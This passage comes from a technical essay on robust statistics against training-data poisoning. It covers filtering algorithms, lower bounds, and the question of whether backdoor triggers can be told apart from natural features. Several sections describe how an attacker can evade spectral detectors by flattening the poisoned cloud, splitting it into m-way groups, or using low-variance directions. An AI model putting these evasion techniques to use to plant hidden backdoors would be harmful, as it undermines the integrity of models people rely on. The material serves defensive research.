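2. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the mean along the top eigenvector.
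3. Keep the scores of the εn highest-scoring points, and set all the other scores to zero.
4. Draw a threshold uniformly between zero and the highest score, remove every point whose score reaches it, and return to step 1.

In each round, the filter removes each point with probability equal to its score divided by the highest score. It therefore removes at least as many poisoned points as clean ones on average if the poisoned points account for at least half of the total score left after step 3.

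Suppose the top eigenvalue is 1+λ, with λ above 8β²/ε. Before step 3, the scores of all the points add up to n(1+λ). Stability limits the clean points to roughly n of this total, so the poisoned points must account for most of the excess, at least (2/3)nλ. The list of the εn highest scores is long enough to include every poisoned point, so its total is also at least (2/3)nλ, which is more than 5nβ²/ε. The clean points on the list contribute at most about 2nβ²/ε, less than half of its total, because stability limits how much removing any εn clean points can change the sum of squares.

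The actual ratio is often much better. With 5% poison in a Gaussian cloud at δ = 4 and plenty of data, the poisoned points account for about 92% of the score on the list. A filter with a low enough stopping threshold would remove about eleven poisoned points for every clean one.

Bad luck could accumulate over many rounds even if each round goes well on average, so Diakonikolas and Kane track the number of clean points removed plus the number of poisoned points remaining. This total starts at no more than 2εn, cannot fall below zero, and does not rise on average in any round. A standard result on random processes then implies that it stays below 6εn throughout with probability at least 2/3. The filter must eventually stop because each round removes at least the highest-scoring point. In experiments on real datasets with planted outliers, it typically stopped after a few rounds.

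The method removes some clean points by design. In 2009, Klivans, Long and Servedio also removed outliers by projecting onto the top eigenvector, but for a different learning problem. Their rule removed only points that were certain to be outliers, and the resulting error grew with the logarithm of the dimension.

### Decoys

The filter recomputes the top eigenvector in every round because an attacker can make the first one misleading, as Lai and colleagues describe. In 500 dimensions with 5% poison, the attacker puts a tenth of the poison at ±22.4 along one axis, half on each side. These decoys don't shift the mean, but they raise the variance along that axis to about 3.5. The attacker places the rest 5 standard deviations away in a perpendicular direction, which moves the mean by about 0.22 but raises the variance in that direction only to about 2.1. The top eigenvector therefore points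 along the decoys' axis and contains no information about the shift in the mean. The filter would remove the decoys first and find the other group in a later round.

Lai and colleagues' own algorithm avoids the problem differently. It discards the farthest points, then splits the space into an upper half, spanned by the eigenvectors with the larger eigenvalues, and a lower half, spanned by the rest. The remaining poison is not far enough away to add much variance to every direction at once, so the variance in the lower half must be close to normal, and the sample mean is accurate there. The algorithm then repeats the procedure on the upper half. Nine halvings reduce 500 dimensions to one, where the algorithm uses the median. The errors from the halvings add up to order ε√log d, so the total error still depends slightly on the dimension.

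### What the theorems guarantee

The guarantee depends on the assumptions about the clean data and on whether the attacker can delete clean points. The table gives the errors and sample sizes, with values for ε = 5% and d = 500, and omits constants and additional logarithmic factors.

| Clean data | Contamination | Order of the error | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, known covariance | Adaptive | ε√log(1/ε) = 0.087 | d/ε² = 200,000 |
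| Gaussian, known covariance | Huber | ε = 0.05 | d/ε² = 200,000 |
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | Adaptive | √ε = 0.22 | d/ε = 10,000 |

*On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) notes that the error in the first row is the best possible if the clean data are only known to be sub-Gaussian. An attacker can hide the difference between two such distributions in their tails. For exactly Gaussian data, the Tukey median reaches error of order ε even under adaptive contamination, but computing it takes exponential time.

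Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, give evidence that fast algorithms cannot bring the error down to order ε if the attacker can both add poison and remove clean points, even obliviously. They show that this takes more than polynomial time for any algorithm that uses the data only through estimated averages of chosen functions, a class that includes spectral methods and most other known techniques.

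The obstacle disappears under Huber contamination, where the attacker can only add points. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that reaches an error of order ε from about d/ε² points, in time almost proportional to the size of the dataset. The standard filter cannot bring the top eigenvalue much below 1 + ε log(1/ε). The new algorithm projects the points onto many nearly perpendicular directions at once, which separates clean points from outliers more sharply and lets it bring all but a few eigenvalues down to 1 plus a term of order ε. The sample mean is then accurate in most directions, and a slower search handles the few that remain. The error improves on the standard filter's by a factor of about √log(1/ε), which is modest at realistic poison levels (1.7 when ε is 5%).

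The assumption that the covariance is known matters much more. If it is unknown, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues can still estimate the whole Gaussian, but they need a sample of order d²/ε². For 500 dimensions and 5% poison, d²/ε² is 100 million points.

### An error that no estimator can avoid

Contamination can turn two different Gaussians into the same distribution, so more data cannot bring the error below order ε. For example, let p₁ and p₂ be the density curves of two Gaussians with variance 1 and means 0 and 0.132. When the curves are drawn on the same axes, the area under their upper outline is 1.053. Dividing the outline's height by this area gives the density of a probability distribution, Y.

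The curve p₁ accounts for 1/1.053 = 95% of Y, and the remaining 5% is the sliver where p₂ rises above p₁. If the clean data come from p₁, an attacker can therefore produce Y by adding 5% poison distributed like that sliver. If the clean data come from p₂, the attacker can produce the same Y with 5% poison distributed like the sliver where p₁ is higher. The statistician sees Y in both cases and has to give the same estimate, which is at least 0.066 away from one of the two means. In d dimensions, the attacker does this along a single direction and leaves the others unchanged.

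With unlimited data, 0.066 is also the largest error that 5% Huber contamination can cause in the one-dimensional median. No estimator can therefore improve on the median in that setting, even by a constant factor.

### A small eigenvalue does not mean clean data

The poisoned points in this construction are unremarkable. If the clean mean is 0, they lie to its right, about 1.3 standard deviations away on average, and raise the variance along that direction only from 1 to 1.05. A defender who concluded from the small top eigenvalue that the data were clean would be wrong, since one point in twenty is poisoned. The certificate would still be correct, because it guarantees only that the mean has not moved far, and the mean has moved by 0.066. An attacker can even leave the covariance unchanged.

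The certificate also depends on assumptions that the corrupted data cannot confirm, including the bound on ε and the clean covariance. Suppose the clean variance along some direction is 0.2 but the defender believes it is 1. An attacker with 5% of the points can then add 0.8 to the variance along that direction without producing an unusually large eigenvalue. This can move the mean by about 0.2, or nearly half a clean standard deviation in that direction. Flynn and colleagues found that triggers along directions of low clean variance were also the most effective, so an attacker may have a separate reason to choose those directions.

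### How much data the theorems need

The defender needs 200,000 points because the mean of n clean points misses the true mean by about √(d/n), which falls to ε only when n reaches d/ε². At that sample size, γ = d/n equals ε², or 0.0025 in the example. The random-matrix example, with γ = 0.1, had 5,000 points, which is 40 times too few. If the defender pools all ten CIFAR-10 labels, ε drops to 0.5% and the defender needs 20 million points, but the training set has only 50,000 images.

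The two theories are compatible when the sample is large enough. With γ = ε², the BBP threshold is θ = ε. A Gaussian cloud crosses this threshold at a mean shift of about δ = 1, which moves the overall mean by about ε. Poison too weak to produce a separate eigenvalue therefore causes no more than the unavoidable error.

This agreement does not hold with only 5,000 points. At δ = 4 the poison produces a clearly visible eigenvalue of 1.99 but moves the mean by only 0.2, while sampling error alone moves it by about 0.32. A bound of order √(d/n) + ε√log(1/ε) therefore does not guarantee that a robust estimate would be better than the ordinary mean. The filter's guarantee is even weaker. A sample whose mean is off by 0.32 cannot be stable with a β below 0.32, so the proof that the filter removes at least as many poisoned points as clean ones applies only when the top eigenvalue exceeds about 17.

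The algorithms can still run on smaller samples. Lai and colleagues report that their code takes a couple of seconds on a laptop for 5,000 points in 500 dimensions, the size of the example. It may also work well at that size, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

The weaker guarantee for data with bounded variance requires only about 10,000 points, before constants and logarithmic factors, which is closer to a practical sample size. But its error is of order √ε = 0.22, about the same as the 0.2 by which the poison at δ = 4 moves the mean if the defender does nothing.

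## A middle view: outliers with a fixed shape and free locations

The unavoidable error of order ε comes from a specific attack, in which the outliers are drawn from the thin region between two density curves. This region has a sharp edge with no points on one side, and accidental contamination rarely looks like this. Some researchers therefore study models that restrict the outliers without fixing their distribution.

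The main example is mean-shift contamination, where each outlier is a draw from N(z, I) and the attacker chooses only the centre z. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2025) place this model "in between fully adversarial and random settings".

### Reasons to restrict the attacker

An estimator is *consistent* if its error tends to zero as the sample grows. Huber contamination rules this out whenever a fixed share of the data is bad, but weaker adversaries may not. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studies one such weaker adversary. The clean labels are an exact linear function of d Gaussian inputs, and the attacker may add anything to the other labels, but independently of the inputs. Even if only 10% of the labels are clean, on the order of 10d points are enough to determine the function exactly.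 However, the best known fast algorithms need on the order of 100d, and the paper gives evidence that a gap of this kind is unavoidable for fast algorithms.

Some naturally occurring data also come close to the mean-shift model. A geneticist who tests thousands of genes for a link to a disease computes a z-score for each. In theory the irrelevant genes' scores follow N(0, 1), but correlations among them can shift them all together. In a simple model with correlation 0.2, a shared random factor one standard deviation above its mean moves the centre of the irrelevant scores to 0.45 and narrows their spread to 0.89. The statistician Bradley Efron therefore recommended estimating the centre and spread from the data. The relevant genes then act as outliers, with the same noise around different centres. Kotekal and Gao (2024), in *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference*,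 asked whether Efron's recommendation can work when, for example, a quarter of the scores are outliers. Under Huber's model it cannot, no matter how many genes the study covers.

### Removing the noise

In the one-dimensional case, every point, clean or poisoned, is the sum of a centre and standard Gaussian noise. A fraction 1−ε of the centres equal the clean mean μ, and the attacker chooses the rest. The noise blurs the distribution of the centres, and *deconvolution* reverses this blurring.

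The tool is the characteristic function, the average of e^{itx} over the data at a frequency t. For a sum of independent parts, it is the product of the parts' characteristic functions, so

E[e^{itx}] = e^{−t²/2} · [(1−ε)e^{itμ} + εq(t)].

The factor e^{−t²/2} comes from the noise, and q(t) is the average of e^{itz} over the attacker's centres, so |q(t)| ≤ 1. The statistician estimates the left side from the data and divides by e^{−t²/2} to get an estimate of the expression in brackets.

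Kotekal and Gao give a short proof that the bracket determines μ. At every frequency t, the bracket lies within ε of the point (1−ε)e^{itμ} in the complex plane. If some other value μ′ were the mean, the bracket would also lie within ε of (1−ε)e^{itμ′}. At t = π/(μ−μ′), these two points are on opposite sides of the origin, 2(1−ε) apart. Discs of radius ε around them do not touch if ε is below one half, so with unlimited data the statistician can rule out every wrong candidate.

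Under Huber contamination, the outliers need not contain any Gaussian noise. Dividing by e^{−t²/2} then magnifies their contribution, which may no longer fit in a disc of radius ε, and the proof fails. The sliver attack is an example that a mean-shift attacker cannot produce, because the sliver's density is zero on one side of its edge, while Gaussian noise around any set of centres gives a density that is positive everywhere.

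An estimator benefits from the known noise shape only if it uses it. The median does not, so a mean-shift attacker can harm it as much as a Huber attacker can. Collier and Dalalyan (2017) proposed estimators for shifted outliers in *Minimax estimation of a multidimensional linear functional in sparse Gaussian models*, but in one dimension these only matched the median's rate. Kotekal and Gao instead use a simple grid search to find the candidate whose disc fits the bracket best over a range of frequencies.

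### The price of accuracy

Let η be the largest error that the statistician will accept. With n points, the average of e^{itx} has a random error of about 1/√n, and dividing by e^{-t²/2} magnifies this to e^{t²/2}/√n. If ε is large, say 0.4, separating two candidates a distance η apart requires a frequency t of order 1/η. The method therefore needs 2^{Θ(1/η²)} points, where the exponent lies between two constant multiples of 1/η². Kotekal and Gao's lower bound implies that no other method can avoid this growth.

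Less poison makes the discs smaller, so they separate at a lower frequency, of order ε/η, and the number of points needed falls to e^{Θ((ε/η)²)}, which is still large. With 5% poison, even at the best frequency, the random error shrinks to the size of the gap between the discs only at about 1.5 million points for candidates 0.05 apart and about 12 trillion for candidates 0.025 apart.

Kotekal and Gao also state the result the other way round. With k outliers among n points, where k is between √n and n/4, the smallest achievable worst-case error is of order

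(k/n)/√log(ek²/n).

Under Huber contamination the error is of order k/n, so fixing the outliers' shape reduces the error only by a factor of the square root of a logarithm. With 5% of the data poisoned, and ignoring constants, that factor is 1.9 for 5,000 points, 3.0 for a million and 4.8 for a trillion.

Mean-shift structure helps more when contamination is heavy. As the share of outliers approaches one half, the error grows without bound under Huber contamination but still tends to zero under mean-shift contamination, as long as the clean points outnumber the outliers by a margin that grows faster than √n.

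### An algorithm for many dimensions

A one-dimensional estimator can handle d dimensions if it is applied along enough directions, but the number of directions grows exponentially with d. The 2025 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues was the first to run in time polynomial in n and d. It tolerates any ε up to 0.49, does not need ε as an input, and requires roughly d/η² + 2^{O(1/η²)} points. The exponential term is added to the term containing d, whereas the search over all directions multiplies the two.

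The algorithm first computes an ordinary robust estimate, which lies within a constant distance of the clean mean, and subtracts it from every point. From here on, μ is the clean mean after this shift, a short vector that the algorithm still has to estimate.

The next step uses second moments. For a point with centre m, the average of xxᵀ − I is mmᵀ, because the noise contributes I. In the average over the whole dataset, the clean points contribute (1−ε)μμᵀ, and the outliers can only add to it. If this matrix is small along some direction, μ must have a small component along it, so the rough estimate is already good enough there. The estimate needs refining only along the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

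An attacker could make many eigenvalues large by placing centres far away in many directions. To prevent this, the algorithm multiplies each point's contribution by a weight of roughly e^{−γ(‖x‖²−d)} and subtracts a slightly smaller multiple of I. A centre at m then adds about mmᵀe^{−γ‖m‖²}, whose only nonzero eigenvalue is ‖m‖²e^{−γ‖m‖²}. This eigenvalue is at most 0.37/γ, however far away the centre is. At most about 1/(γη²) eigenvalues can therefore exceed a threshold of order η². The contribution from μ keeps most of its weight because μ is short.

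A larger γ eliminates more directions, but it gives very large weights to the few unusually short points. Averaging these out takes about e^{dγ²} points. Setting γ = 1/√d makes e^{dγ²} a constant, and one round reduces d dimensions to about √d/η². The algorithm then projects fresh data onto the remaining directions and repeats the step.

Once these rounds stop helping, the algorithm raises γ to about 1/(η√k), where k is the number of dimensions left. Each round now halves the dimension and needs e^{O(1/η²)} points, which the one-dimensional problem requires anyway. The rounds continue until about 1/η² dimensions remain. This subspace is small enough for the algorithm to apply the one-dimensional estimator along exponentially many directions. It then combines the result with the rough estimate for all the discarded directions.

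The algorithm is efficient in the sense that its running time is polynomial in the sample size, but the sample size is exponential in 1/η². If the target error η is 0.05, then 1/η² is 400. In 500 dimensions, leaving out constants, the algorithm would eliminate only about 100 dimensions, and searching the other 400 is infeasible. With 5% of the data poisoned, the ordinary filter's error is already of order 0.087. The new algorithm is more attractive when perhaps 40% of the data are outliers and an error of 0.4 is acceptable, because 1/η² is then about 6.

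### Which kinds of noise allow consistency

The Gaussian is an expensive case because its characteristic function falls so quickly. In 2026 Diakonikolas and colleagues worked out what happens for other noise distributions. Suppose that the statistician's candidate differs from the true mean by a vector v of length at least η. Exposing the error requires a frequency vector ω, measured in cycles, with two properties:

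- The product ω·v is at least about ε away from every whole number. Otherwise the two means produce nearly the same phase, and the attacker can hide the difference.
- The characteristic function of the noise is not too close to zero at ω. Otherwise the division magnifies the sampling error too much.

Let κ be the absolute value of the characteristic function at the best such frequency, for the v that is hardest to expose. Under mild conditions, about d/κ² points are enough, and even in one dimension some power of 1/κ is necessary. The table gives sufficient sample sizes in one dimension, omitting logarithmic factors and constants (including the constant in the Gaussian exponent).

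| Noise around each centre | Order of the sample size | Value for ε = 5%, η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | 1/η² | 10,000 |
| Laplace | ε²/η⁴ | 250,000 |
| Sum of three uniforms | ε⁴/η⁶ | 6 million |
| Gaussian | e^{(ε/η)²} | 70 billion |

The centre is easier to find when the density has sharp features, such as the two jumps of a uniform density or the pointed peak of a Laplace density, because these features are in the same place for most of the points. Summing more uniform variables smooths the density, so the number of samples needed rises towards the number needed for a Gaussian.

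Consistency is impossible for some noise distributions. If the characteristic function is exactly zero beyond some frequency, as it is for the density proportional to (sin πx/πx)², the attacker can hide small errors completely. The error then stays at order ε, as under Huber contamination.

These results concern sample size, and the algorithm behind them searches an exponentially large set of directions. In *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms*, Kalavasis, Kothari and colleagues (2026) give a method that is also fast in high dimensions if the characteristic function decays slowly, as it does for Laplace noise. The method tolerates contamination up to some fixed level. It does not require light tails and covers some distributions with infinite variance.

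### Where the attacker's noise would come from

All these guarantees need the attacker's points to carry the same noise as the clean ones. Kalavasis and colleagues call the model "noise-oblivious" because the attacker commits to the centres before the noise appears. They point out that contamination often happens before some of the noise enters the data. A sticker on a real road sign is roughly such a case, since the attacker chooses the sticker but does not control the variation from lighting, distance and camera. Adding one fixed vector to randomly chosen clean examples also fits the model. The planes that Tran and colleagues relabelled as birds do not fit it, because they vary like planes rather than birds.

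An attacker who can upload finished files doesn't have to satisfy the condition. They can look at an image, choose a shift that cancels its noise, and so put the point anywhere. Even if the condition holds for the images, a deep network may not preserve it in its representations.

The condition is one-sided, as Diakonikolas and colleagues show in an appendix to the 2025 paper. Extra Gaussian noise in the outliers is harmless, because the statistician can treat it as randomness in the centres, but consistent estimation is impossible if the outliers have less noise than the clean points. To prove this, they take Huber-contaminated data and add independent Gaussian noise to every point. The clean points then have both the original noise and the added noise, while an outlier may have only the added noise. A consistent estimator for this data would also give consistent estimates under Huber contamination,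 which is impossible. A defender therefore cannot repair the data by adding the missing noise. An attacker can easily submit outliers with too little noise, for instance identical copies of one point.

The defender also has to know the shape of the noise very accurately. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1.05 but the defender divides as if it were 1. At t = 2.5, which is close to the best frequency for candidates 0.05 apart, this error shrinks the bracket by 27%, while 5% poison can move it by only 0.05 from its clean position. In one dimension, Kotekal and Gao can estimate the scale of Gaussian noise from the contaminated data itself. For an unknown covariance in high dimensions, the 2025 paper leaves open whether a fast algorithm exists. Diakonikolas and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that a trusted clean sample can replace the formula for the noise, but a defender of a neural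 network may not have such a sample.

The defender can limit the damage from a wrong noise assumption by first computing a worst-case robust estimate and then considering only candidates within its guaranteed error. The true mean is among these candidates, so the restriction does not reduce accuracy if the noise assumption holds. If the assumption fails, the final error is at most twice the worst-case bound.

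### Arbitrary outliers are also an assumption

Those who favour intermediate models can reply that Huber's model is also a modelling choice. Collier and Dalalyan think that Huber's model and the shifted-outlier model are probably both false in real applications, but value them as ways to compare estimators. They also point out that Huber's outliers all come from a single distribution, whereas each of theirs can have a different one. Both models assume that the clean data follow a distribution from a known family.

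The reply is convincing for accidental contamination. If a quarter of a geneticist's z-scores are outliers, Huber's model implies a worst-case error of at least 0.43 standard deviations, even with unlimited data. That figure assumes the outliers are arranged to imitate a shifted Gaussian, and there is no reason to expect this of genetic data. An attacker who knows about the detector has a reason to arrange them that way, so for deliberate poisoning the reply depends on whether something outside the attacker's control adds the noise. The worst-case assumption also matters less when there is little poison, since the corresponding error at 5% contamination is only 0.066 standard deviations.

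## Can an attacker who knows the test avoid producing a spike?

An attacker who knows the defender will check the top eigenvalue can keep it from rising. In the Gaussian toy model, where clean points come from N(0, I), the attacker can flatten the poisoned cloud until it adds no variance, or divide the poison among several directions so that each receives only a little. Both methods limit the harm the poison can do.

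### Poison that leaves the covariance unchanged

A shifted cloud adds variance because its mean lies away from the clean mean. The attacker can compensate by giving the cloud less spread of its own. Suppose every poisoned point has coordinate exactly a along the direction v and is standard Gaussian in all other directions. The variance of the mixture along v is

(1−ε)·1 + ε·0 + ε(1−ε)a².

The first term is the spread of the clean points, the second is the spread of the poison, and the third comes from the gap between the two means. When a = 1/√(1−ε), the terms sum to exactly 1 and the population covariance is the identity matrix, as it is for clean data. A defender who relies on the covariance therefore cannot detect the poison, however many points they collect.

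If ε is 5%, the poison sits at 1.026 and moves the mean by 0.051. Added poison cannot move the mean further without raising the variance, because spreading it out along v would itself add variance. The harm is therefore of order ε, as the filter's certificate guarantees, and smaller than 0.066, the error that no estimator can avoid.

The identical coordinate of the 250 poisoned points in the running example doesn't reveal them, because any 250 points in 500 dimensions lie on a common hyperplane. With much more data, the shared coordinate would become real evidence of poisoning, so the attacker might spread the points out along v. If their standard deviation along v is 0.5, they have to be centered at 0.89, and they move the mean by 0.044.

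The flattened cloud has less noise than the clean data, so it falls outside the mean-shift contamination model. An attacker whose outliers must have the same noise as the clean data cannot compensate for the shift.

An attacker who can also remove clean points can move the mean more than four times as far. Suppose they delete the 5% of clean points that lie lowest along v, which lowers the variance, and put the same number of points at 2.31. The population covariance is again the identity, but the mean has moved by 0.22. The certificate's inequalities allow a shift of at most about 0.23.

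### Dividing a spike

In the running example, 250 of 5,000 points form a cloud at δ = 4 and produce a spike of strength 0.76, well above the BBP threshold of 0.316. If the attacker instead divides these points equally among three perpendicular directions, still at distance 4, each group is only 1.67% of the data. The three spikes then have strengths of 0.27, 0.27 and 0.25, all below the threshold, and no eigenvalue leaves the bulk. The sum of all 500 eigenvalues still rises by 0.79, or 1.8 standard errors, but to use this rise, a defender would have to know the total clean variance to about one part in a thousand.

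This protection depends on the sample size. With about 7,000 points and the same ε, the threshold falls to 0.27 and the strongest spikes start to emerge, whereas the flattened cloud stays hidden at any sample size.

Splitting the poisoned points into groups doesn't help an attacker who only wants to move the mean. The three groups shift it in different directions, so it moves by 0.115 instead of 0.2. More generally, an attacker who uses m equal groups and keeps every spike just below the threshold can move the mean by about √(ε√γ) = 0.13, whatever m is. Splitting does let individual points lie farther from the clean mean. A single group would have to come within 2.58 standard deviations of it to avoid detection, while three groups can stay at 4. The extra distance could matter for a backdoor, which needs the network to respond strongly to the trigger.

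Attackers can do something similar with real images. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) tested "m-way" attacks, in which the attacker splits the poisoned images into m groups and alters a different pixel in each group. At test time the attacker alters all m pixels at once, which strengthens the trigger. A test based on the top eigenvector missed most of the poison in a two-way attack.

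Hayase and colleagues explain that the poison often separates from the clean data along a direction in which the clean data vary little, and the top eigenvector misses that direction. They therefore estimate the clean mean and covariance with a robust method and use them to rescale the data. They then score each point along several leading directions combined, giving more weight to those with more variance. In one two-way attack with 250 poisoned images, scoring the rescaled data by the top direction alone left 97 of them in the training set, while the combined score left 30.

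Rescaling cannot help in the toy model, where the clean variance is already equal in every direction and the sample is too small. This kind of limit sometimes applies to every test, not only to eigenvalue tests. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove in their paper on statistical-query lower bounds that any method needs a number of points proportional to d to tell an equal mixture of two Gaussians from a single Gaussian.

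A normal spectrum therefore rules out only a single shifted Gaussian cloud well above the threshold. The data may still contain a cloud that is flattened, split or weak.

### Moments beyond the second

A defender could respond to the flattened cloud by checking third moments. The mixture's third central moment along v is −0.10, while a Gaussian's is zero. A defender who knew v would probably notice this difference with 5,000 points, since the standard error is 0.035. But the defender doesn't know v, and data in 500 dimensions have about 21 million distinct third moments, compared with 125,000 second moments. The attacker can also match the Gaussian's third moment, and then its fourth.

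Diakonikolas and colleagues turned this idea into a general lower bound. They take a one-dimensional distribution A and a unit vector v, and let P_v be the distribution that follows A along v and is standard Gaussian at right angles to it. The algorithm has to learn about v or A without being told v. The proof has three main steps:

1. Choose A so that its first m moments equal those of N(0, 1). Any comparison of moments up to order m then gives the same result for P_v as for pure noise.
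2. Consider how P_v looks along another direction v′, where t is the cosine of the angle between v and v′. The projection is tX + √(1−t²)Z, with X drawn from A and Z from N(0, 1). Two random directions in 500 dimensions typically have t around 0.045, so the projection is almost entirely Gaussian noise. The small contribution from X shows up mainly in its low moments, which the attacker has matched. As a result, P_v and P_v′ are nearly uncorrelated, with a correlation of order |t|^{m+1}.
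3. Choose exponentially many directions that are all nearly perpendicular to one another. An estimated average that is sensitive to one of the resulting distributions is insensitive to almost all the others.

A statistical-query algorithm, which accesses the data only through such averages, therefore needs either exponentially many averages or very precise ones. The necessary precision corresponds to about d^{(m+1)/2} points, ignoring smaller factors. Each additional matched moment raises the exponent, and if m can grow without limit, no polynomial number of queries and points is enough.

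The barrier that keeps fast algorithms from reaching an error of order ε comes from a construction of this kind. Diakonikolas and colleagues start from a Gaussian whose mean differs from 0 by a little more than order ε and adjust its density with a polynomial until the low moments match those of N(0, 1). The adjustment must remove probability in some places and add it in others, which is impossible under Huber contamination.

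This result has limited practical importance. The number of moments the construction matches grows only like (log 1/ε)^{1/4}, which, ignoring constants, is 1.3 for ε = 5% and 1.9 for ε = one in a million. The filter's guarantee also still holds under the theorem.

The attacker gains much more when the defender does not know the clean covariance. Suppose the clean variance is 0.2 along v and 1 in every other direction. The attacker splits 5% poison into two Gaussian clouds with variance one in every direction, centred at 3.9 and −3.9 along v. The mixture's variance along v is

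0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × (1 + 3.9²) ≈ 1.

The covariance of the data is the identity and the odd moments vanish by symmetry, so the first three moments match those of a standard Gaussian. This holds even though the centres of the poisoned clouds lie 8.7 clean standard deviations from the clean mean. A defender who knew v would easily detect the poison from the fourth moment along v, which is about 16 instead of 3.

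Diakonikolas and colleagues use this construction to show that a statistical-query algorithm needs either close to d² points or exponentially many queries to estimate the clean covariance to within a factor of two. For 500 dimensions, d² is 250,000. The result holds under Huber contamination if ε is small enough. It also suggests that the d²/ε² points needed by the known fast algorithms reflect a real obstacle. Hayase and colleagues ran into this obstacle because they had only 5,000 clean images per label, each represented by 4,096 numbers. They had to project the data onto far fewer dimensions before estimating the covariance, which risked discarding the direction that contained the poison.

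### Hardness from hidden cliques

Statistical-query bounds don't rule out success by other kinds of algorithms. *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage* (Brennan and Bresler, 2020) addresses this by relating robust estimation to the *planted clique* problem. The task is to decide whether a clique, a group of vertices all joined to one another, has been added to a random graph in which each pair of vertices is joined with probability one half. Exhaustive search can do this even for small cliques, but computer scientists widely believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can when the clique is much smaller than the square root of the number of vertices.

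The application is *sparse* mean estimation, where at most k of the mean's d coordinates are nonzero. With clean data, the statistician can average the points and keep the k largest coordinates in absolute value, which takes about k log d points for a fixed error. When a fixed fraction of the points is poisoned, an exhaustive method still needs only about k log d points, but the known fast algorithms need about k² log d, which is 100 times as many when k = 100.

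Brennan and Bresler show that this gap is probably unavoidable when k is much smaller than √d. They give a fast procedure that turns a graph without a hidden clique into pure Gaussian noise, and a graph with one into a poisoned sample whose clean mean is sparse. A fast estimator that succeeded with far fewer than k² points could be used to tell which kind of graph the procedure started from. More precisely, a polynomial-time algorithm needs roughly k²ε²/τ⁴ points to reach error τ, even under Huber contamination.

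The result depends on an assumption somewhat stronger than the usual planted-clique conjecture. It assumes the problem stays hard even when the algorithm receives a little information about where the clique is, such as a division of the vertices into groups with one clique member in each. As evidence, Brennan and Bresler prove that statistical-query algorithms and tests based on low-degree polynomials of the data both fail on this problem. If the assumption is correct, the bound covers every polynomial-time algorithm. For the related problem of testing whether a contaminated Gaussian has mean zero, Canonne and colleagues supplement the clique argument with a direct bound on low-degree tests, which also holds under Huber contamination.

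In these sparse instances, Brennan and Bresler's procedure produces the same kind of poison that Diakonikolas and colleagues had used, a Gaussian cloud placed so that it cancels the clean mean. For example, if the clean mean is 0.2 along v, 5% poison at −3.8 brings the overall mean to zero. The two clouds are then 4 standard deviations apart. This is the running example with a different origin and a sparse v.

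The worst-case theorems are thus proved by analyzing a random, average-case instance. To show that no fast algorithm can handle every attacker, it is enough to find one distribution of attacks that defeats all fast algorithms. A random hidden direction is convenient because the algorithm has no advance information about it. A hard random instance implies that the worst case is hard, but not that any other particular instance is. For example, with 5,000 points, the cloud at δ = 4 still produces a visible spike.

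### Is a trigger just another feature?

All these calculations assume that the clean data are Gaussian, so any departure from a Gaussian is a sign of poison. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that a trigger cannot be distinguished from a natural feature without further assumptions, a point NIST also makes.

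They illustrate the argument with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Another example uses an ordinary model trained on unaltered ImageNet data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make such a model answer "tennis ball", so the ball works as a trigger that no attacker planted.

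The argument holds for a detector that uses only the training set, because the same photographs could exist whether an attacker added the hats or many of the cats happened to be wearing them, and the detector must give the same answer in both cases. The experiments illustrate how poisoned data could pass for natural data, but they don't prove that a given attack achieves this. The hats were added digitally, and Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge that more careful editing could make them look more natural. A person looking at the pictures might well notice the edits.

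*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the number of possible data points is infinite, then for every detector there is a clean distribution and a poison distribution for which the detector does no better than a coin toss. This holds even though the detector knows the clean distribution exactly and the poison distribution must be very different from it. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, where the number is finite, the paper calculates that a detector with a 10% error rate against every attack would need more than 10^3697 training examples.

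For example, suppose the clean data is uniform over an enormous set, and the attacker secretly chooses a random thousandth of that set and draws the poison from it. The clean and poison distributions barely overlap, but the sample looks exactly like clean data until it contains repeated points.

The order of moves matters because a detector that knows the poison distribution in advance can use a standard likelihood-ratio test, which has the smallest possible error and succeeds with enough data. The theorem also does not require the poison to be harmful, and images drawn from a random thousandth of the clean distribution would probably not plant a backdoor. Pichler and colleagues do construct a harmful example for a much weaker detector, which projects the data onto one fixed direction and checks whether the result is Gaussian. An attacker who knows the direction can flip labels and shift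 points without changing the distribution of the projection, but a defender who looked in other directions could still find the poison.

An attacker's ability to hide a trigger therefore depends on what the defender may assume. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, define a trigger as a change that leaves the true label unchanged. Putting a hat on a dog does not make it a cat, so a hat that makes a model answer "cat" counts as a trigger whether or not anyone planted it. Applying this definition requires knowing the true labels, which a possibly poisoned dataset does not provide.

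Manoj and Blum also describe a case where a defender can detect contamination. Suppose a wide margin separates the two clean classes, and a trigger can move a point by no more than that margin. If the training set contains enough triggered examples with wrong labels, no linear classifier can fit all the data with the expected margin, which exposes the attack. Without a limit on the trigger, the attacker can use a direction in which clean data do not vary. A linear classifier can then learn both the true rule and the backdoor without any training errors. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs does not grow with the clean dataset, so their share can be tiny. Yet a defender with a trusted clean sample could find this poison easily, because only poisoned points are shifted in that direction.

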